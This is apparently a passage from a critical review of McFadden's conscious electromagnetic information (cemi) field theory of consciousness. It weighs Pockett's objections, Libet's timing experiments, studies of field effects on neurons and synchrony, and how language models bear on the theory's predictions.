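This explains why most of the field could be unconscious, but not which information becomes conscious. A neuron is receptive because of its membrane voltage, whatever the field around it represents, so limiting reception to one neuron in a hundred reduces the number of receivers without selecting what information they receive. McFadden would say that the receptive neurons are the ones involved in an undecided action, as when a child runs in front of a car. But then synaptic input has brought those neurons near threshold, so ordinary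 neural processing does most of the selecting.

McFadden conceded that his theory's lack of a clear prediction about the overall field might be a weakness. He still expected some correlation, and noted that stable patterns in the EEG last about 80 milliseconds, close to the 75–100 milliseconds within which people perceive successive stimuli as simultaneous. The similarity is suggestive, but neural processing on the same timescale would also produce it. He added that a large, regular EEG rhythm may contain very little information. In his theory, the size of the field is therefore a poor measure of consciousness, although a field must be large enough to affect neurons.

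Pockett later found a different explanation. In a 2007 update to her commentary, Pockett, in *Difficulties with the Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, argued that the patterns probably exist in humans, as they do in rabbits and cats, but that scalp electrodes are too far away to detect them. In tissue without further sources, a voltage pattern that repeats every L millimetres weakens with distance z roughly as

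e^(−2πz/L).

A pattern repeating every 3 mm would thus keep only about 0.2% of its strength after another 3 mm. Simulations of patterns like those in rabbits indicate that electrodes must be within about 2.5 mm of the cortex to resolve them, or 4.5 mm with spatial filtering. Pockett proposed recording directly from the brain's surface in patients who already have electrodes there to locate the source of their epilepsy. This would test her theory more strictly than McFadden's, because he could attribute any mismatch to the part of the field that neurons do not download.

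### Whether the field can reach the neurons that act

Pockett's third difficulty also concerned this loss of detail. She doubted that patterns which spread and smear as they move through the brain could keep enough structure to affect distant neurons. McFadden answered that distortion need not matter. If one group of neurons, by firing, reproducibly changes the field around a second group, and so the second group's chance of firing, information has passed between them. Synchronous firing can also amplify and relay the signal.

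McFadden is right that a distorted signal can still carry information. But the amount depends on how many different patterns the receiving neurons can distinguish, and fine detail fades fastest with distance. If a distant field conveys little more than the overall level of activity, it cannot carry the information that distinguishes one face from another. Relaying the signal through neurons helps, but then the neurons carry the information over distance and the field acts only nearby.

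Pockett (2012), in *The Electromagnetic Field Theory of Consciousness*, restated the objection more strongly. She says that the fields weaken with the cube of distance, so that ten times the distance leaves a thousandth of the strength. She concludes that the patterns exist only within a few millimetres of their source, and that most are therefore too far from the motor areas of the cortex, let alone the spinal cord, to cause behaviour directly. But McFadden's second paper does not require direct action on the spinal cord, and the field of a broad sheet of synchronised cells weakens more slowly with distance than that of a small group. Jones (2013), in the review *Electromagnetic-Field Theories of Mind*, reports that Pockett also allowed in 2011 that a field might act on the neurons that generate it and so eventually influence movement. That is close to what McFadden needs, provided the local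 effect is strong enough.

### Libet's experiments

The other half of Pockett's third difficulty concerned timing. In Benjamin Libet's experiments, people made a simple movement whenever they felt like it and used a clock to report when they had first felt the intention. An EEG signal called the readiness potential began before the reported intention, by up to about 500 milliseconds according to McFadden and about 350 according to Pockett. If the brain prepares a movement before the person decides to make it, the decision seems to come too late to cause it.

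McFadden replied that a small number of neurons first produce a weak field, which an EEG can detect but which does not affect firing. In his account, the field grows as more neurons fire in synchrony, until it influences neurons that initiate the movement and either reinforces or stops it. The person becomes conscious of the intention at that point. Libet had himself suggested that consciousness could veto an action that began unconsciously.

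The account is consistent with the recordings, but McFadden constructed it to fit them. He cites no evidence that the field begins to affect motor neurons at the moment people report an intention. He also says that the field will affect firing "if, and only if, the action is voluntary", after explaining that the field's influence is what makes an action voluntary. This can count as a prediction only if there is an independent way to identify voluntary actions.

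McFadden is more convincing when he says that neural theories face the same difficulty. If a conscious decision is a pattern of neural activity, earlier unconscious activity must have caused it too.

Later experiments made Libet's timing harder to interpret. Pockett and Purdy found in 2010 that when people moved because of a specific decision, the readiness potential was shorter and began at about the same time as the reported intention. Other researchers found that events after a movement could change the reported time of the intention. For example, participants who received false feedback that they had moved later than they did also reported a later intention. Pockett concludes that people do not experience initiating a movement and only infer afterwards that they must have willed it.

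But if reported times are this unreliable, they cannot show that consciousness came too late. Pockett's stronger evidence is that people's feeling of control does not always match their actual control, as when damage to the right parietal cortex makes patients feel that someone else is moving their hand. Even this does not rule out a role for consciousness in planning or deliberation. Jones notes that Pockett and her colleagues limited their conclusion to the simple control of movement.

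### Rival field theories

McFadden's theory and Pockett's came to differ mainly over whether the conscious field influences behaviour. In her 2000 book, Pockett had proposed that consciousness could influence behaviour through the field's effect on neurons. By 2002 she doubted this, and by 2012 she had decided that her theory did not need it. In her theory, a pattern in the field can be an experience whether or not it acts on anything, which is why McFadden spoke of a "ghost in the machine". He also objected that she had not said which patterns were conscious.

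Pockett tried to fill that gap in 2012 by hypothesizing that conscious fields have a particular shape, with a negative layer at the surface of the cortex and two positive layers below, separated by a neutral one. The neutral layer corresponds to layer 4 of the cortex, where the branches of the cells point in all directions, so their fields should cancel. Motor areas have no layer 4, so under this hypothesis they should be unable to produce experience.

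As evidence, Pockett cites experiments by Desmurget and colleagues on awake surgical patients. Stimulating the parietal cortex made patients feel an intention to move, and stronger stimulation made them believe they had moved when they had not. Stimulating the premotor region produced real movements that the patients denied making. This fits her hypothesis, though she had formed it by asking how areas whose activity she already considered unconscious differed anatomically. The result is also awkward for McFadden, because electrically stimulating neurons that initiate movement was not enough to make the movement conscious. He could reply that a crude pulse contains none of the information in the brain's own field.

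The neurophysiologist E. Roy John proposed a third theory, in which loops of activity between the thalamus and the cortex set up a resonating field that corresponds to a conscious percept. McFadden criticised John for having no mechanism to transfer information from the field to neurons, "other than recruiting neurons into a resonating field". But recruiting a neuron is an effect on the neuron, so the exception covers much of what McFadden said was missing. Jones groups John's theory with McFadden's because both treat the information in a field as conscious. He reports that John found distant brain areas synchronised with no time lag and took this as a sign that the field coordinated them. A shared input reaching both areas at once could also synchronise them without a lag.

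Daniel Dennett and Susan Blackmore, among others, had rejected the problem that all three theories were meant to solve. They argued that experience is less unified than it seems, so there may be nothing for a field to bind. McFadden accepted that people take in only five or six objects in a scene at a time, but replied that the mind must still combine the parts of each object. His example is the "impossible triangle", which nobody could recognise as impossible from a single corner. The example shows that the brain combines information about the whole figure, but not that a field does so, since his imaginary network of people also reports the triangle correctly.

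### The theory's later standing

The theory never entered the mainstream, but researchers continued to discuss it. In *Neural Theories of Mind*, the psychologist Uttal (2005) rejected field theories as resting on a superficial analogy. This reasonably describes the step from "fields are unified" to "fields explain unified experience", but it does not address McFadden's claims about neurons. Uttal also rejected the other main classes of mind-brain theory and doubted that anyone would ever explain how the brain produces the mind.

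Jones, who has his own field theory, was more sympathetic in 2013, concluding that field theories "can't be easily dismissed". But he objected that McFadden had not explained how abstract information could be both a private experience and a measurable field, how a field puts each colour in its proper place in an image, or why people whose fields overlap are not telepathic. In the same period, McFadden claimed support from new laboratory findings, a claim that Conscious Entities treated as an open question in *CEMI vindicated?*

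Interest grew enough for the *Frontiers* journals to publish a collection of 14 papers, with McFadden as one of seven editors. In their editorial, *Electromagnetic field theories of consciousness*, Hunt, Schooler and colleagues (2024) describe such theories as "promising and growing". The group is still small, since six of the 14 papers have at least one of the editors as an author. Hunt and colleagues also say that most physicalist theories are really electromagnetic ones, because electromagnetic forces hold the brain's matter together. That broad definition would include the neural theories that McFadden opposes, so their popularity would not support his claim about the field between neurons.

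Pockett continued to defend her version. In *Consciousness Is a Thing, Not a Process* (2017), she wrote that artificial consciousness was possible but would require a fundamentally different approach from current AI. In *What are Conscious Sensations?* (2023), she again favoured electromagnetic patterns and urged researchers to stop studying the subject. McFadden compared his theory with the global workspace and integrated information theories in *Carving Nature at its Joints* (2023).

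In his contribution to the *Frontiers* collection, McFadden complained that most reviews of consciousness pass over electromagnetic theories. This is partly true. Anil Seth and Tim Bayne's 2022 review *Theories of Consciousness* lists electromagnetic field theory in a table but discusses only four other families of theory in detail. The survey by the broadcaster Closer To Truth, however, has a separate electromagnetic class, with entries for both *McFadden's Conscious Electromagnetic Information Theory* and *Pockett's Conscious and Non-Conscious Patterns*. But the survey aims to map the whole range of theories, so a theory's inclusion is little indication of how many researchers accept it.

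Assessments of AI consciousness can also omit field theories because of a starting assumption. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues adopted the working assumption that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. McFadden denies this, so his theory is excluded from their list of indicators by definition, and its absence doesn't reflect a judgment of the evidence. In 2025, by contrast, Percy and colleagues chose field theories as the worked example for their framework on artificial consciousness.

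## How the predictions of 2002 have fared

In the first paper, McFadden drew eight predictions from his theory and called the evidence then available "entirely consistent" with it. Much of that evidence concerned evoked potentials, the small EEG responses to a stimulus or movement that appear when researchers average many repetitions.

| Prediction | Evidence offered in 2002 | Would a purely neural theory lead us to expect it? |
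|---|---|---|
| 1. Stimuli that reach awareness change the field enough to affect motor neurons | Synchrony and evoked potentials accompany perception | The synchrony, yes; the field's effect on motor neurons, no |
| 2. Stimuli that do not reach awareness make no such change | Evoked potentials shrink as people stop noticing a repeated stimulus | The shrinking, yes |
| 3. More complex conscious thinking goes with a more complex field | EEG is more complex in creative thinking and dreaming, less so in coma and deep sleep | Yes |
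| 4. Agents that disrupt the interaction between field and neurons cause unconsciousness | Anaesthetics disrupt synchronous firing and reduce EEG amplitude | The evidence, yes |
| 5. People are more alert when the field is more likely to affect firing | Evoked potentials grow with attention and shrink in deep sleep and coma | The evidence, yes |
| 6. Everyday external fields barely disturb the brain's field | Calculations of how weakly they enter the head | Yes |
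| 7. More conscious animals have stronger coupling between field and neurons | None | No |
| 8. Consciousness behaves like a field | Nothing direct | No |

Most of this evidence would look the same if neurons alone produced consciousness, because the field reflects what neurons do. More varied neural activity makes a more varied field, whether or not the field contributes to consciousness. Anaesthetics act on synapses as well as changing the field, so either change could cause the loss of consciousness.

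The two views differ where the field itself acts on neurons or shapes experience, and McFadden had little evidence on those points. He knew of no data on the seventh prediction. He also knew of no evidence on whether fields from unconscious areas, such as the retina and brain stem, fail to affect motor neurons, or on whether activity in those areas would become conscious if its field did affect them. He thought tinnitus might be an example of such activity becoming conscious, since it is associated with ephaptic transmission.

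In 2021 McFadden expanded his list of predictions to thirteen. He writes on his website that there is "abundant evidence" for numbers 1–8 and that numbers 8–13 remain to be tested. Number 8, which is in both groups, is that suitably shaped radio or microwave fields should strengthen or block a motor response. He called this untested in his 2020 paper, and it fits poorly with his argument that mobile-phone fields alternate too fast to interact with brain waves. He also added predictions that memory involves strong field changes, that conventional computers will never be conscious, and that computers working through field interactions will be. He now lists the prediction about alertness as untested, although he offered evidence for it in 2002.

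### Experiments on field effects

In 2013 McFadden described his 2002 evidence that the field affects neurons as "mainly circumstantial", but by then he had three new experiments to report.

In the first, Fujisawa, Matsuki and Ikegaya (2004) used slices of rat hippocampus. A drug can make such slices produce a rhythm of about 40 cycles per second. The researchers left the slices untreated and imitated this rhythm's field with electrodes, then injected current into a single cell. The cell fired after about 38 milliseconds without the field, but with it the cell first fired after about 160 milliseconds and then produced a more sustained rhythmic burst. The delay also depended on when in the field's cycle the current arrived.

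The second experiment used fields closer to the brain's own. Fröhlich and McCormick (2010), in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity*, studied the slow oscillation, in which cortical networks alternate between activity and silence. McFadden reports that they measured fields of about 2 V/m in the visual cortex of anaesthetised ferrets. They then applied fields of similar strength to slices of ferret cortex that were spontaneously producing the oscillation. According to *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, steady fields of 0.5–4 V/m made the oscillation faster by shortening its silent phases. Alternating fields close to the natural rhythm made it more regular.

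McFadden gives 0.25–0.5 V/m as the weakest field that altered the network, while Ruffini and colleagues give the threshold as 0.5 V/m. Such a field changes each cell's membrane voltage very little, but it acts on many connected cells at once, and their synapses amplify the effect.

Fröhlich and McCormick also calculated, in real time, the field that the slice's activity would produce. The oscillation strengthened when they added to this field and weakened when they opposed it. *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS)* notes that earlier work had not directly shown a causal role for the brain's own field in cortical networks.

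In the third experiment, Anastassiou and colleagues (2011) blocked synaptic transmission in slices of rat brain, made 25 neurons fire steadily by injecting current, and applied a field of about 1 V/m. The field shifted the neurons' impulses towards a particular point in its cycle but did not change how often they fired. This supports McFadden's later suggestion that fields recruit neurons into synchrony. It is weaker support for his 2002 account of the will, in which the field determines whether a neuron near its firing threshold fires.

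These results strengthen the physiological case because networks turned out to be more sensitive than McFadden had supposed, although the 2 V/m in ferret cortex is only a tenth of the highest value he had cited for living cortex. The 0.2 V/m that Freeman recorded during smelling is just below the lowest figure for the ferret slices and above the 0.1 V/m at which Ruffini and colleagues say circuits begin to respond. The comparison is loose, because slow fields influence neurons most readily and Freeman's bursts were much faster than the slow oscillation.

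### From applied fields to the brain's own

The fields that experimenters apply may be more uniform than the brain's own, so it also matters whether tissue can influence other tissue through the field it generates. Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, cut slices of visual cortex in two and left the halves touching. They set the pace of the slow oscillation in one half with tiny puffs of glutamate, a chemical that excites neurons. In 10 of 16 slices, the frequency in the other half shifted in the same direction after about 17 seconds on average, though the two halves did not settle at exactly the same frequency.

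The signal still crossed when the researchers put a Teflon barrier between the halves, so leaking chemicals are an unlikely explanation. When they turned one half upside down, the signal crossed but no longer changed the rhythm. A field effect should behave this way because it depends on how cells are oriented in the field. However, the signal was weak, and a response of about 530 µV at its source measured only 6.7 µV at 1.5 mm and 3.5 µV at 3 mm. Hunt and MacIver describe related work in which slow waves crossed cuts of up to 400 micrometres.

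The slow oscillation is the dominant rhythm of deep sleep, and Rebollo and colleagues describe it as the brain's largest spatially synchronised pattern. Some of the clearest evidence for the field's influence therefore comes from a rhythm typical of unconsciousness, when, according to the fifth prediction, that influence should be at its lowest. McFadden could reply that such a regular rhythm carries little information, as he says of epileptic seizures, but the fifth prediction is about whether the field affects firing, regardless of how much information it carries.

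Recent experiments have moved to living animals. *Parametrizing alternating current stimulation for neuromodulation* reports that in anaesthetised rats, applied fields with median strengths of about 0.8 to 6 V/m often changed firing rates, but only slightly. The fields less often brought impulses into step with their own rhythm, but the effect was pronounced when they did. In *Neuronal effects of epicranial current stimulation in macaque cortex*, stronger fields brought impulses further into step when the current was spread widely, but not overall when it was focused.

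Fakharian, Taeckens and colleagues (2026), in *Coordination of spike timing among the neurons of the cerebellum*, recorded from 154 Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's large output neurons, while marmosets made rapid eye movements. They applied no field. Half a millisecond after one cell fired, the firing rate of a neighbour in the same small group rose by about 26 impulses per second. They consider this consistent with ephaptic coupling, which usually extends 30 micrometres or less in these cells.

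This is good evidence that neurons influence each other electrically during normal behaviour, but it does not favour McFadden's account of consciousness. People with severe damage to the cerebellum have trouble moving but remain conscious. If electrical coupling in the cerebellum helps to time the signals that guide the eyes, fields can contribute to movement without making the underlying neural activity conscious, contrary to the second prediction.

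Hunt and MacIver also cite Pinotsis and Miller's 2023 work as showing that ephaptic coupling between cortical regions plays a causal role in memory. Pinotsis and Miller inferred that influence from statistical models of recordings and did not alter the field. To prove that the brain's own field changes behaviour, researchers would have to cancel it in an animal performing a task, leave the synaptic signals intact, and see the animal act differently. Fröhlich and McCormick's feedback experiment came close to this in brain slices, but none of the work in living animals did it.

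### Synchrony as a marker of consciousness

McFadden wrote in 2013 that synchronous firing was "probably the strongest" correlate of consciousness. He relied particularly on an experiment by Wilke, Logothetis and Leopold (2006), who trained monkeys to respond to a red dot by pulling a lever. With distracting white dots on the screen, the monkeys sometimes missed what happened to the red dot. Firing in V1 and V2, the first two areas of the visual cortex, was the same either way, but 9–30 Hz fluctuations in these areas' local field potential varied with what the monkeys perceived. Faster fluctuations, of 30–50 Hz, varied with perception only in V4, a later area.

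McFadden took this to mean that synchrony reflects perception of the dot while firing rate does not. But he inferred the synchrony from the field potential, which mainly reflects synaptic input, so the result could equally mean that V1 and V2 received different signals from elsewhere. Firing rates do follow perception in later areas. Sheinberg and Logothetis had reported in 1997 that about 90% of the cells they recorded in the monkey's temporal cortex fired according to which of two competing images the animal perceived.

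Two other experiments in McFadden's 2013 review partly count against his theory. Bauer and colleagues (2009) made part of a display flicker 50 times a second, too fast for people to notice. McFadden says this synchronised the neurons responding to that part, and people then detected a target there more readily. That suggests synchrony helps to direct attention, but these people were unaware of the flicker that produced it. Biederlack and colleagues (2006) found that synchrony among visual neurons in anaesthetised cats changed with the arrangement of a pattern, matching how bright the pattern appears. Synchrony can therefore carry visual information in an unconscious animal.

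Synchrony could also be useful for neural reasons. Pascal Fries proposed that a neuron's excitability rises and falls rhythmically, so a signal has more effect if it arrives when the receiving neuron is excitable. McFadden objected in 2020 that neurons can distribute information without firing in synchrony, and that only field theories require it. If so, consciousness without synchrony would be stronger evidence against field theories than against neural ones.

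A large test in 2025 made synchrony look less important. The Cogitate Consortium had supporters of the global workspace and integrated information theories commit to opposing predictions, then recorded brain activity in 256 people by three methods while they looked at images. Supporters of integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the cortex would stay synchronised for as long as a person saw an image, but the researchers did not find this. Some predictions of the global workspace theory also failed, notably that there would be a burst of activity when the image disappeared. The study did not test the cemi theory, which does not require those particular areas to stay synchronised. But if synchrony were the best marker of consciousness, it should have lasted as long as the experience did.

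On this evidence, synchrony often accompanies attention and perception, but McFadden's ranking of it as the strongest correlate of consciousness no longer holds. He had suggested a better candidate in the first paper, where he wrote that the complexity of the EEG might track conscious thinking more closely than its amplitude. Casali and colleagues (2013) sent a magnetic pulse into the brain and measured the complexity of the EEG response, which distinguished waking people from those in deep sleep or under anaesthetic. This fits McFadden's third prediction, though neural theories predict it too.

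### What language models show

McFadden argued in the first paper that a robot without a conscious field would be "clearly distinguishable from a person". By 2020 he was making claims about particular abilities, such as working out how to free a rope caught in the spokes of a bicycle wheel, an example he took from the AI researcher Gary Marcus. He argued that people grasp the problem and its solution as a whole because the field holds all the information at once, while a computer only passes it from one step to the next. He thought this explained why conventional computers had shown no signs of general intelligence. On his website he adds that they "can't think in gestalts", meaning whole ideas, such as everything a person associates with a familiar face.

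Language models have since done much of what these claims rule out. In a Turing test that Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in 2025, each judge exchanged written messages with a person and a machine for five minutes, then chose which was the person. When GPT-4.5 was instructed to adopt a human persona, judges chose it 73% of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

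Five minutes of text is a narrow test, and McFadden had in mind a robot that copied a brain without its field, not a language model. Removing the field from a brain might change a person's behaviour even if a machine of another design could behave the same way without one. But McFadden expected a visible difference because conscious actions "make us characteristically human", and few actions are more characteristically human than conversation.

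In 2020 McFadden also listed language comprehension, multi-step calculation, strategic planning and creativity as requiring conscious binding. Current AI models, running on conventional hardware, explain how to free the rope, write long computer programs, plan and carry out extended tasks, and prove mathematical theorems. Such tasks evidently do not require a conscious field, though people may still need consciousness to do them.

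The abilities of language models do not show that they are conscious. If a machine can do something without a conscious field, the field is not necessary for doing it, but the machine might still have experience of some kind. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they would produce human-sounding text, including descriptions of feelings, whether or not they felt anything. McFadden can therefore keep his prediction that conventional computers will never be conscious, but he can no longer expect their behaviour to reveal that they are not.

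McFadden also has to revise his account of what consciousness is for. If a machine can handle whole ideas step by step, evolution did not need a field to make this possible. A field might still have made it faster or more energy-efficient, two advantages that the first paper mentions. He could instead define a gestalt as information held together in a physical field. Conventional computers would then lack gestalts by definition, and their performance could not be evidence for or against the claim.

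McFadden expected his prediction about computers to be tested within a decade or so, as they became faster than the brain. He estimated the brain's speed at a billion billion calculations per second. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2022, but this didn't show whether he was right, because a faster machine does not provide a way to detect consciousness.

### Different firing, same field

The eighth prediction could most directly distinguish the cemi theory from neural theories of consciousness. McFadden predicted that when different firing patterns produce the same net field, people would be unable to tell them apart in experience. Under a neural theory, two patterns that represent different things should feel different even if their fields match. He believed an experiment could in principle decide between the theories, but in 2021 he still listed field-level dynamics as untested.

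One of McFadden's other suggestions for the eighth prediction is weak. He proposed that the field might separate sound into its component frequencies, which would explain how some people hear pure tones within a complex sound. But the inner ear does this mechanically before any signal reaches the brain.

The matched-field experiment is hard even to define. A complete description of the field would reveal which neurons were firing, so researchers would have to compare fields smoothed over some distance. McFadden does not say what distance matters for experience. Researchers would also need to control many neurons individually, measure the field among them and get a report from the subject.

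Marshel and colleagues (2019) took the first of these steps. They trained mice to distinguish two orientations of stripes, then used light to activate neurons in the visual cortex that prefer one orientation. The mice responded as if they had seen that orientation. In mice, cells with different preferences are intermingled, so activating either set should produce similar fields a short distance away. Yet the mice responded differently to the two sets, which favours the neural view. But the researchers did not match the fields, and the activated cells recruited others with the same preference, which may have made the fields differ more. The mice could also only give a learned response, not report what they experienced. No one appears to have run the experiment with matched fields in people, who could say whether two patterns felt the same.
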